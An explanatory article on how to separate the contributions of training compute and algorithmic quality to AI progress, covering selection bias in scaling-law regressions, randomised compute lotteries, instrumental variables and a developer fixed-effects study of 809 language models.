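# Separating algorithms from computing power in AI progress: randomised experiments and instrumental variables

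## Compute, algorithmic quality and the problem of telling them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved because developers train them with more computing power and find training methods that get more out of each unit of it. Analysts can measure computing power roughly, but they cannot observe the quality of a method directly, so they infer it from the improvement that computing power does not explain. To do this, they need to know how much improvement the extra computing power would have brought by itself. Data on published models are a poor guide to this number, because companies decide how much computing power to use partly based on how good their methods are.

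Statisticians and economists have dealt with the same difficulty in farming, medicine and labour markets since the 1920s. They assign the cause at random when they can, and otherwise look for an outside event that changes the cause and has no other connection with the outcome. Researchers have now begun applying both methods to AI progress.

### What the terms mean

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, puts the growth at about fourfold a year over the last decade.

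The count covers the operations that chips actually perform, not the number of chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 per cent of their rated speed. When the company buys more chips, the new connections between them lower the figure to 40 per cent, and engineering work then brings it back to 60. The restored speed already shows up as a larger number of operations, so an analyst who also multiplies the growth of compute by a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain counts the improvement twice.

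Research compute is the computing power that a developer spends on experiments in search of better algorithms, rather than on the final training run of a product. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies.

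Algorithmic quality is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method needs one unit of compute to match what the old one did with three, its algorithmic quality is three times as high. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this quantity over time, usually stated as the factor by which the compute needed for fixed performance falls each year. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since cleaner or better-chosen training data also lower the compute requirement, and most studies cannot separate this effect from that of better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) acknowledges that its estimates include both. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, prefers the name "software progress" for this reason. Here algorithmic quality includes data quality unless stated otherwise.

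Compute is especially hard to account for in distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of the teacher's compute. The usual count of training compute excludes the teacher's, so the small model appears to reflect an enormous algorithmic gain.

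Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. A developer who uses ten times the compute with a method three times as good has thirty times the effective compute, and should get the same performance as the old method would with thirty times the training compute.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from its size, its data or its training compute. A common form, which Whitfill (2025) uses in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is

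loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no amount of either would remove. The exponents α and β set how fast the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training compute rises with the product of N and D. A developer can fit such a formula by training many models of different sizes with one fixed method.

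Because loss is a technical quantity, analysts sometimes prefer a capability index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 test results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that a model's score rises with the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is about 50 per cent when the two are equal. The index can therefore be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which simplifies the analysis that follows.

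### Two questions about compute

"How much does compute matter for AI progress?" can mean two things, and people often slide from one to the other.

The training question asks how performance responds to training compute with the algorithm held fixed. Take one method, train a model with it, then train another with twice the compute and see how much better it is. The answer is the compute slope: the change in performance that one more log unit of training compute causes when algorithmic quality does not change. (A log unit is a factor of about 2.72, and a doubling is 0.69 log units.)

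The research question is how much faster teams discover better algorithms when they have more research compute. Here the algorithm is the outcome, so it cannot be held fixed. An experiment would vary how much compute a team may use for research, let the team change its method freely, and then compare the resulting methods at the same amount of training compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill suggest an experiment of this kind in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) frame the research question as one of substitution, asking how far additional researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a company's inability to get more research compute.

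Cunningham and colleagues treat the two questions as separate relationships in their model. In the first, training compute and algorithmic efficiency together produce capability. In the second, labour, experimental compute and existing AI systems together produce gains in algorithmic efficiency. We can't infer one relationship from an estimate of the other. Doubling training compute could produce a large, predictable improvement in capability while doubling experimental compute barely speeds up discovery, or the reverse.

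The research question and the training question are hard to separate in practice. A company with many chips can do large training runs and also run many experiments, so if experiments lead to better algorithms, its models will have both more compute and better methods. Anyone who then attributes the whole gap between its models and those of a rival with fewer chips to training compute will mistake some of the effect of experiments for an effect of training compute.

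### A simple model and how it goes wrong

About the simplest model one could write down for the training question is

performance = slope × (ln compute + ln algorithmic quality) + noise

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ho and colleagues use the same model in slightly different letters. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, whatever the starting level. The same slope multiplies both terms by definition, since a method twice as good is one that does as much as twice the compute. That symmetry breaks down if an improvement's benefit grows with the amount of training compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found for some important ones.

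Now suppose an analyst collects published models, plots their performance against ln compute and fits a straight line. Algorithmic quality is missing from the plot, because nobody can see it. This would do no harm if quality had nothing to do with compute: good and bad methods would scatter the points above and below the line at every level of compute, and the line would still have the right slope on average. But the developer has usually tried the method out in small experiments before deciding how large a run to pay for. The decision therefore carries information about quality, and the fitted line picks it up. In a large sample,

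fitted slope = true slope × (1 + s)

where s is the slope one would get by regressing ln quality on ln compute, if only one had the data. (More formally, s is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of ln compute.)

The sign of s is unknown. Companies that train the largest models may also employ the best engineers, in which case s is positive and the fitted slope is too steep. Or a company with a better method may stop at a modest training run because that is enough to beat its rivals, which makes s negative and the slope too shallow. Whitfill describes both possibilities and proves the corresponding result for regressions that also include the calendar year. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because developers chose compute in response to algorithmic quality that the analyst does not observe. Collecting more models of the same kind makes the estimate more precise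 but does not reduce the bias.

### Lotteries and instruments

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces the remedies to two ways of thinking. The statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman began with plots of land that were assigned fertiliser A or B at random, so any difference in yields beyond what chance would produce must come from the fertiliser. Economists began with people who choose. In an example that Imbens takes from a 1951 paper by Roy, each person either hunts or fishes, whichever yields more for them, so the fact that two people do different work suggests that they differ in ability. Comparing the fishermen's catch with the hunters' would therefore not reveal what a hunter would earn by fishing.

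AI developers choose how much compute to use, much as Roy's fishermen chose their occupation, so compute can depend on algorithmic quality. Assigning compute at random would remove that dependence, as random assignment did for treatments in Fisher's fields. In an invented example, several developers each have a finished training method and a training run ready to start. A lottery doubles the compute for half the runs, and no one may change their method. The models trained with doubled compute score 3.5 points higher on average on a capability index. Because compute was assigned by lottery, the two groups' methods were equally good on average, apart from chance differences, so the 3.5-point gap estimates the effect of doubling compute. A doubling is 0.693 natural-log units, so the compute slope is 3.5 / 0.693 = 5.05 points per log unit.

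Researchers will rarely assign compute by lottery, so they usually have to look for an instrument, which is something that shifts compute and is related to performance in no other way. *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024) sets out the formal conditions.

- Relevance: the instrument really does change how much compute developers use. The size of this change is the first stage, and if it is small the instrument is weak.
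- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to how good the developers' methods already were, and to anything else that affects performance, as if someone had drawn it by lot.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects performance only through compute. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.

With an instrument that is either on or off, the slope is a ratio of two differences, known as the Wald estimator:

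slope = (average performance with the instrument on − average performance with it off) / (average ln compute with the instrument on − average ln compute with it off)

The simple model shows why this works. The numerator is the slope times the gap in ln compute, plus the slope times any gap in ln algorithmic quality, plus any gap in the noise. Independence and exclusion make the last two gaps zero on average, so dividing by the gap in ln compute leaves the slope. Relevance ensures that the denominator is not zero. With a weak instrument it is close to zero, and small chance differences in the numerator then cause large changes in the estimate.

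Imbens illustrates the ratio with a New York fish market. A plain regression of the logarithm of quantity sold on the logarithm of price gives a slope of −0.54, but price and quantity both depend on how many buyers turn up and how many fish the boats land that day. Storms make fish scarce and presumably leave demand unchanged. On stormy days the log price was 0.34 higher and the log quantity 0.36 lower than on fair days. The ratio of these differences puts the response of demand to price at about −1.1, twice the plain regression estimate.

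The lottery is itself an instrument, and the ratio still gives the right estimate when people do not fully comply with the draw. Suppose only half the winners use their extra compute. Winning then raises ln compute by 0.347 on average and the index by 1.75 points, and 1.75 / 0.347 is again 5.05. Comparing winners with losers without correcting for the unused compute would halve the estimated effect.

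A lottery does not guarantee the exclusion restriction. *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework* (2020) makes this point about medical trials, where randomisation secures independence but exclusion still depends on the context. In the AI case, the obvious danger is that a winning team uses some of its new compute for experiments that improve its methods. Suppose the winners double their training compute and also improve their methods by 10 per cent. The index then rises by about 4 points, and the ratio gives a slope of 5.7. That slope is wrong even though the draw was fair, because the lottery has changed algorithmic quality as well as training compute. A lottery meant to measure the effect of training compute alone has to hold the methods fixed.

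If the compute slope differs between developers, the ratio gives an average slope only for those whose compute the instrument changed, and only if the instrument moved no developer's compute in the opposite direction. Girard and Guyonvarch stress that this average may not hold for other developers. A lottery among university groups, for example, might yield an excellent estimate of the slope for small models but leave the slope for the largest models unknown.

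### From the slope to algorithmic progress

Neither design measures algorithmic progress. Random assignment and instruments, applied to training compute, both identify the compute slope, in the sense that enough data from them would pin it down. Algorithmic progress then follows by subtraction. One takes the total rise in performance over a year, removes the part that the growth of compute accounts for, and converts the remainder back into a factor:

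ln (algorithmic progress) = rise in performance / slope − ln (growth of compute)

If compute grows fourfold in a year, it rises by 1.386 log units. At the lottery's slope of 5.05 points per log unit, that adds 5.05 × 1.386 = 7 points to the index. If the best models gain 12 points that year, algorithms account for the other 5. Dividing 5 by the slope gives 0.99 log units, which means the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.7.

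Without the lottery, an analyst might have fitted a line to published models and found a slope of 7, as would happen if models with twice the compute also tended to have methods about 30 per cent better. From the same year's data, the analyst would attribute 9.7 points to compute and 2.3 to algorithms, and conclude that algorithmic progress was only about 1.4x. The table also includes a slope that is too low.

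| Slope used | Points due to compute | Points due to algorithms | Algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (too shallow) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.0x | 20x |
| 5.05 (from the lottery) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.7x | 10.8x |
| 7 (too steep) | 9.7 | 2.3 | 1.4x | 5.6x |

An error in the slope distorts the estimate twice. If the slope is too steep, the analyst attributes too many points to compute and then converts each remaining point into too small a factor.

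Real estimates are just as sensitive. Ho and colleagues took their slope from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, reasoning that models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average slope was 0.168 units of their index per log unit of compute. Progress at fixed compute was 0.297 units a year, so they estimated algorithmic progress at exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly 6x a year. Using the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20 instead gave about 4x, and using the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12 gave about 20x. They found no good explanation for the low LLaMA 3.1 slope, but also no good reason to exclude it.

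Even if the slope is estimated perfectly, the remainder combines everything other than training compute that raised the score: new architectures, better data, more favourable ways of administering the tests, and perhaps some tuning of models to the tests themselves. It also includes any error in the estimates of compute.

### Why the split matters

Forecasters usually project compute and algorithmic quality separately and multiply them. *From AGI to ASI* describes algorithmic gains as equivalent to a larger fleet of chips, which holds while both trends continue. The split matters when one trend changes. If money or electricity ran short and training compute stopped growing, the invented index above would keep rising by 5 points a year under the lottery's slope, but by only 2.3 under the naive one. From their own data, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms would add about 0.3 units a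 year at fixed compute, while the frontier as a whole has been rising by about 0.55.

Such a forecast assumes that algorithmic progress would continue as before. But a shortage of chips would also reduce the compute available for research, and whether progress would then slow is the research question. The answer also determines how seriously to take a "software intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to software research are high enough for such a loop. However, they guess that compute makes up about two thirds of the cost of research. Under a standard assumption about how compute and labour combine, a fixed supply of research compute would then cut those returns to a third of their value, which puts all the estimates below the level the loop needs.

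Laws that refer to training compute depend more immediately on the split. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons. It is hard to say how often that will be necessary, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. At 3x, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years, and at 60x in under seven months.

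Barnett considers a stricter regime, in which governments would forbid training runs above some limit and monitor all large clusters of chips. Algorithmic progress would force them to keep lowering the limit, and eventually dangerous models could be trained on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett concludes that to hold AI back for more than a few months, governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research. They could conceivably do this by capping research compute, since chips are easier to inspect than ideas, but a cap would work only to the extent that discovery depends on that compute.

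## The standard regression on published models and its selection bias

The usual way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fit one scaling law to published models from many years, with a term that slightly improves the predicted performance for a given amount of compute each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports the best-known regression of this kind, which covers more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of about 1.5 to 64.

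In August 2025 Whitfill showed that selection bias could make such an estimate wrong even with perfect data and an unlimited sample. The algebra is sound, and a fairly mild link between developers' methods and the amount of data they use would double the estimate. Whitfill also tentatively suggests that the regression overstates progress about ninefold. The evidence for that figure is a gap between two exponents, but selection bias cannot explain most of the gap.

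### A scaling law with a yearly trend

The researchers collected about 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had enough information to use 231 of the models. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate the results. They measured performance as loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank.

They started from the scaling law given earlier, in which loss falls with the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D. They then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows at a constant rate. With t for the number of years since a reference date, the law becomes

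loss = E + a · exp(−α_year · t) / N^α + b · exp(−β_year · t) / D^β

One more log unit of data lowers the logarithm of the last term by β, and one more year with no extra data lowers it by β_year. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as β_year / β log units of data, which is the rate at which algorithms get better at using data. The ratio α_year / α is the corresponding rate for parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates add up to the rate of algorithmic progress.

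In the March 2024 preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, β was 0.040 and β_year was 0.036. The ratio of β_year to β is 0.9 log units a year, so the data needed for the same result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Parameters contributed only 0.004 / 0.068, or 0.06 log units a year. The researchers corrected errors in their data before final publication. The estimate of β then fell to 0.030, β_year rose slightly to 0.038, and the halving time in their preferred version of the law fell from 8.4 months to 6.1. The headline figure of about 8 months reflects a median of 7.5 across the versions they tried. Before and after the corrections, nearly all the estimated progress came from better use of data, so a bias in the data term would matter most.

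The researchers chose among about 90 versions of the law by comparing how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The preferred version did well, with an R² of about 0.91. But a biased law can pass this test. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, that pattern also holds among the models left out, so a law with the wrong coefficients will predict their loss quite accurately.

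The researchers warn that larger scale and better algorithms arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. If datasets grow steadily over time, few models have datasets that are unusually large or small for their date, so the estimates become imprecise. This helps explain why the interval is so wide. Selection bias shifts the whole interval, and readers can't detect that shift from the interval's width.

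### Differences between developers in the same year

Taken literally, the law with a yearly trend implies that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. In 2025, as Whitfill points out, this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than universities. Whitfill therefore adds a term for what the trend misses:

ln (data efficiency) = p · t + ε

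Data efficiency is the part of algorithmic quality that concerns the use of data, and p is its true yearly growth. ε is how far a particular developer is above or below the trend. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with the year by definition, because any part of it that rose steadily over time would already be part of p.

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill supposes that the models are so large that only data limit them, and that enough data would bring the loss down to zero. Taking logarithms then gives a straight-line relationship:

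ln loss = constant − β · ln D − β · p · t − β · ε

An analyst who fits this line to published models knows D and t but not ε. Selection bias arises if ε is related to D. As before, s measures that link, here as the amount by which ε rises with one more log unit of data among models from the same year. It equals the covariance of ln D and ε divided by the variance that ln D still has after the analyst removes its yearly trend. Let g be the growth of datasets, in log units a year. In a large sample, Whitfill's formulas reduce to

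fitted β = β · (1 + s)

fitted β_year = β · (p − g · s)

estimated progress = (p + g) / (1 + s) − g

The year coefficient is also wrong, even though ε is unrelated to the year. Whatever slope it estimates, the regression has to reproduce the average fall in loss over time, which is β · (p + g) in log terms. If it attributes too little of that fall to growing datasets, it attributes too much to the year.

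Suppose algorithms truly improve by 0.5 log units a year, datasets grow by 1.0 log units a year, and the variance of ln D within a year is 4. Then s is −0.25 if the covariance is −1, and +0.25 if it is +1.

| Covariance of ln D and ε | Fitted β | Fitted β_year | Estimated progress, log units a year | Time for data needs to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 β | 0.75 β | 1.0 | 8 months |
| 0 | β | 0.50 β | 0.5 (correct) | 17 months |
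| +1 | 1.25 β | 0.25 β | 0.2 | 42 months |

All three rows have the same true rate and the same average fall in loss. The analyst reports twice the true rate when the covariance is negative, and less than half the true rate when it is positive and of the same size.

Whitfill's theorem is that estimated progress is too low if developers with better methods use more data, and too high if they use less. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data help, that algorithms have improved, and that s is greater than −1. If s were −1, developers with more data would use it so much less efficiently that every model in a given year would have the same loss. If s were below −1, models in the regression would get worse with more data. In the published regressions they get better, so s seems to be greater than −1.

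### Which way the correlation runs

Whitfill does not claim to know the sign of the bias. The two arguments given earlier for compute also apply to data. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, or a company with better algorithms may stop at a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its rivals.

The argument about rivals fits a commercial race better than a sample drawn largely from research papers. But the sample could still have a negative correlation because of how its models were selected. A paper about a small model usually needs a clever method to get published, while a very large model may attract interest because of its size. The researchers' rules may have strengthened this effect, since they gave priority to the models with the lowest loss when a paper reported ten or more. These filters would leave the sample with small models whose methods are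 unusually good.

The sign of the correlation may also have changed over time. Among newer models, Ho and colleagues find a steeper compute slope when they pool all developers than when they compare models within a family, which suggests a positive correlation.

Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the bias could be, using the real dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2012–2023 sample but invented losses, so that the true answer was known. The true exponent was 0.37 and true progress was 45 per cent a year (strictly 0.45 log units, or a factor of 1.57). He drew a random ε for every model, set its correlation with ln D at values from −1 to 1, and fitted the usual regression 1,000 times for each value. Estimated progress was 16.5 per cent a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 per cent with a correlation of −0.5.

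These magnitudes depend on how much developers in the same year differ. Whitfill guessed the standard deviation of ε, setting it at half the average progress since the reference year, and warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. If the differences were half as large, the fitted slope would be distorted roughly half as much.

Under the formula for estimated progress, the results of 16.5 and 93 per cent are consistent with each other only if datasets in the real sample grew by about one log unit a year, with s at about 0.25 in either direction. The worked example above is therefore close to the simulated case.

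### The gap between 0.37 and 0.04

The simulation does not measure how strong selection was in the real data, so Whitfill turns to experiments in which one team trains many models by the same method. In these experiments, algorithmic quality cannot vary with the amount of data, so selection bias cannot arise. They give a data exponent of around 0.37, while the regression gave about 0.04. Estimated progress is β_year / β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 as β makes the estimate about nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and adds that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

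The size of the gap depends on which estimates of the two exponents we use. The 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed 240 training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues had plotted in 2022. Hoffmann's team had estimated 0.285 from their own runs, but their fitting procedure stopped too early. The 0.04 comes from the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The final version gives 0.030, which would make the overstatement twelvefold by the same argument.

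Selection seems unlikely to produce a gap of this size, according to a calculation that is not in Whitfill's note but uses only its formulas. If the true exponent is 0.37 and the fitted one is 0.04, then 1 + s is 0.04 / 0.37, or 0.11, and s is −0.89. Among models from the same year, each extra log unit of data would have to come with about 0.89 log units worse data efficiency. A developer with ten times as much data as a rival would use it nearly eight times less efficiently, so its effective advantage would be only 1.3-fold. Something like this might happen if all developers were aiming for the same loss and stopped when they reached it, but it is hard to believe of a few hundred models from research papers, many of them written for quite different purposes.

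A more serious difficulty is that the ninefold correction changes β but not β_year, although selection would have distorted both. With datasets growing by one log unit a year, the preprint's coefficients imply that the logarithm of the loss fell by 0.040 + 0.036 = 0.076 a year, which means the loss fell by about 7 per cent. Selection bias does not affect this total, because ε is unrelated to the year. But if the true exponent were 0.37, the growth of datasets alone would have cut the loss by 0.37 log units, or 31 per cent, every year. The two figures are compatible only if algorithms became worse by about 0.8 log units a year, so that developers needed more than twice as much data each year for the same result.

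The conclusion does not depend much on how fast datasets grew. If selection alone explained the gap, any dataset growth above about 0.11 log units (12 per cent) a year would imply that true progress was negative. Selection therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless a decade of research made language models less efficient.

The same reasoning limits how much selection could have biased the estimate. If algorithms did not get worse and datasets grew by one log unit a year, s was at least about −0.47, and the true exponent in the simplified model was at most about 0.076. The table shows the true rate of progress that the preprint's estimate of 0.9 log units a year would imply at different values of s.

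| s | Data efficiency of a same-year model with ten times the data | True progress, log units a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.47 | 0.34 times as high | 0 | 1.0x |
| −0.25 | 0.56 times as high | 0.43 | 1.5x |
| 0 | the same | 0.90 | 2.5x |
| +0.25 | 1.8 times as high | 1.38 | 4.0x |

The estimate is fragile. It could overstate progress ninefold, since true progress would be 0.1 if s were −0.42. The gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is not evidence of an overstatement that large, because most of that gap must have another cause.

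A cruder check in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which needs no estimate of β, suggests that the regression somewhat overstates algorithmic progress. The researchers looked for later models that matched the loss of an earlier one and compared the compute used to train them. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and a similar comparison with a later model, ALiBi, gave 16.6 months. Their preferred regression gave 6.1 months. The researchers do not rely on this check because it uses few models and the result depends on which model they try to match, but the difference is in the direction that a negative correlation would predict.

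### Measurement error

The recorded size of a dataset may simply be wrong. Random errors in an input make the fitted slope too shallow, because they spread the points out sideways without changing their heights. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. As *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains, its size depends on how large the errors are relative to the true range of the input, and no amount of extra data removes it. In the simplest case,

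fitted slope = true slope × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

In a regression that includes the year, the relevant variance is again that among models from the same year. Errors would have to make up 89 per cent of the variance in recorded dataset sizes to shrink 0.37 to 0.04. If that variance were 4, as in the worked example, the errors would have a standard deviation of 1.9 log units, so a typical record would be too high or too low by a factor of six or seven.

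Errors of that size are conceivable for some of these models, because researchers disagree about what counts as data. Some of the older models were trained on 100 to 1,000 passes through a small dataset. The regression counts the dataset once, and counting every pass would raise the recorded size by 4.6 to 6.9 log units, although repeated text is worth much less than new text. For about 100 of the models, the researchers did not know the number of passes. When they dropped those models and counted every token (a word or piece of a word) processed in training, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass through the data, it was 1.7 months, and the interval was so wide that it included no progress.

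Even so, measurement error is subject to the same limit as selection. If a developer's dataset is recorded as ten times larger than it was, the developer appears in the regression to have had ten times the data and used it ten times less efficiently. Recording errors therefore create a negative correlation between data and measured efficiency, and they enter the formula for estimated progress just as a negative s does. The bound of −0.47 applies to selection and recording errors combined, so together they could have cut the exponent roughly in half, but not to a ninth of its value.

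After the researchers rechecked their data, β fell from 0.040 to 0.030. If errors in the records had flattened the slope, correcting them should have raised β. The change is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, however, so it is only weak evidence against such attenuation.

### Functional form and the scale of the models

Most of the gap probably comes from comparing exponents that belong to different formulas. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted

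loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The exponent of 0.37 applies only to the last term. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of data, that term is 0.36 of the total loss of 2.53. Adding data therefore lowers the total loss at an initial rate of about 5 per cent per log unit, because 0.366 × 0.36 / 2.53 is 0.05. Whitfill's simplified model has no other terms, so the same exponent makes the total loss fall at a rate of 37 per cent per log unit. This is why the growth of datasets seemed to require such an enormous yearly fall in loss.

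The exponent in the regression also applies to only one term, which makes up a little under half of the fitted loss at the regression's starting values, so the response of total loss to data is about 0.02. The experimental figure is less than three times as large, but the ratio depends on scale. The experimental formula gives a response of about 0.11 for a model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens, and about 0.03 for one with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. The ratio ranges from nearly six for the small model to about 1.4 for the large one.

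The regression's preferred version also leaves out E, the loss that no amount of data or parameters would remove. Fitting a curve that levels off above zero with a power law that falls to zero gives too small an exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, demonstrate this with six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. Omitting the irreducible loss nearly halved the exponent on the number of parameters, and they warn that in practice the error can exceed a factor of two. They also question whether a single data exponent exists. In the same training runs that produced the 0.37, they found data exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on model size.

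*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) provides a fairer comparison. It reports controlled experiments, fitted without an irreducible loss. Its exponents were 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, compared with 0.040 and 0.068 in the preprint regression. The parameter exponents almost agree, but the data exponents differ by a factor of about 2.4.

| Source of the exponents | Irreducible loss in the formula | Data exponent | Parameter exponent |
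|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, controlled runs | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, controlled runs | none | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, preprint | none | 0.040 | 0.068 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, final version | none | 0.030 | 0.083 |

The data exponents from the two sets of controlled runs differ by a factor of almost four, although neither set can be affected by selection bias. A difference of that size between an experiment and a regression is therefore not evidence of selection bias by itself.

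The researchers who ran the regression had noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the scale of the models in their sample. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Within roughly that range, the curves from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams have similar slopes, and they diverge clearly only for much smaller or larger models, so the sample contains little information about which set of exponents is right. This defence is reasonable, and it amounts to the functional-form explanation that a steep law with a floor and a shallow law without one are hard to tell apart over a limited range.

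The researchers give little weight to the regression's omission of irreducible loss. When they added it, the exponents barely changed and the halving time was still 5.4 months. But the fit put the irreducible loss at about zero for one of the main benchmarks, which cannot be right because text is not perfectly predictable. The sample is too noisy to estimate the irreducible loss, and without that estimate the regression will keep producing exponents that are too small.

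Functional form could thus account for most of the gap, leaving a roughly twofold difference in the data exponent. Selection and recording errors may explain some of that difference but are unlikely to explain all of it, because a twofold error from those causes would again imply almost no algorithmic progress. Other differences between the studies probably matter too, such as the text used for testing and the inclusion of older architectures in the regression. Whitfill's warning about bias still holds, but the ninefold figure should not be used to correct published estimates.

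A wrong formula can also distort the year coefficient directly. The regression assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of data by the same factor for small and large models. Cunningham and colleagues regard this kind of model as misspecified, because much of the progress so far has favoured large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an improvement that helps more at larger scale will appear to bring gains year after year, even if nobody discovers anything new. The year coefficient may therefore include some gains that come from scale.

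### Randomise or find an instrument

Whitfill ends with two remedies. The first is to run an experiment that assigns compute or algorithms at random, which makes s zero apart from chance. Training each of a set of algorithms at compute levels chosen in advance achieves the same result. Either design would also produce accurate records, which would deal with measurement error. To deal with scale-dependent improvements, the experiment would have to cover a wide range of compute.

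Nobody can now run a randomised experiment on the developers of 2012 to 2023, so the second remedy keeps the observational data and looks for an instrument. The instrument would have to shift compute among developers in the same year. It could also correct for recording errors if it were unrelated to them, but it would not show which functional form is right. Whitfill does not propose a particular instrument.

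## Comparing developers with models released since 2022

Without an experiment or an instrument, an analyst can remove some of the selection bias by comparing models only with others from the same developer. Suppose Company A's methods are always five times as good as Company B's, and A also trains larger models. A single line fitted to both companies' models is too steep, because A's models have better methods as well as more compute. If the analyst gives each company its own constant, called a fixed effect, A's line can lie above B's, and only the differences within each company determine the slope they share. Constants for release periods account for improvements that all developers share.

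Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this method to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier, while developers' own techniques matter more among smaller models. Their data point to a large role for compute at the frontier but cannot support a figure that precise.

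### The regression on 809 models

The researchers measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after correcting for random guessing. Scores flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent, so they converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and fitted

log-odds = constant + slope × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

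The three release periods each last nine to twelve months. Ten major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, each have their own effect. The other developers fall into three groups by the average size of their models, and each group shares one effect. The model effect is whatever remains, for example from unusual fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), specialisation or errors in the data.

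The slope is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent. Dividing any other effect by the slope converts it into compute. The effect of the last period relative to the first is 0.69, which is equivalent to 0.88 orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared algorithmic progress was roughly 3.5x a year. But the middle period has almost the same effect as the last, which would mean that shared progress stopped in early 2024. That seems unlikely, which suggests that the period effects are noisy.

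Differences between developers are large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. Some of this advantage may come from compute missing from the data. The researchers count the use of teacher models as a developer's technique, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can achieve. The estimated advantages for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are around tenfold, but the standard errors are so large that these developers could have no advantage.

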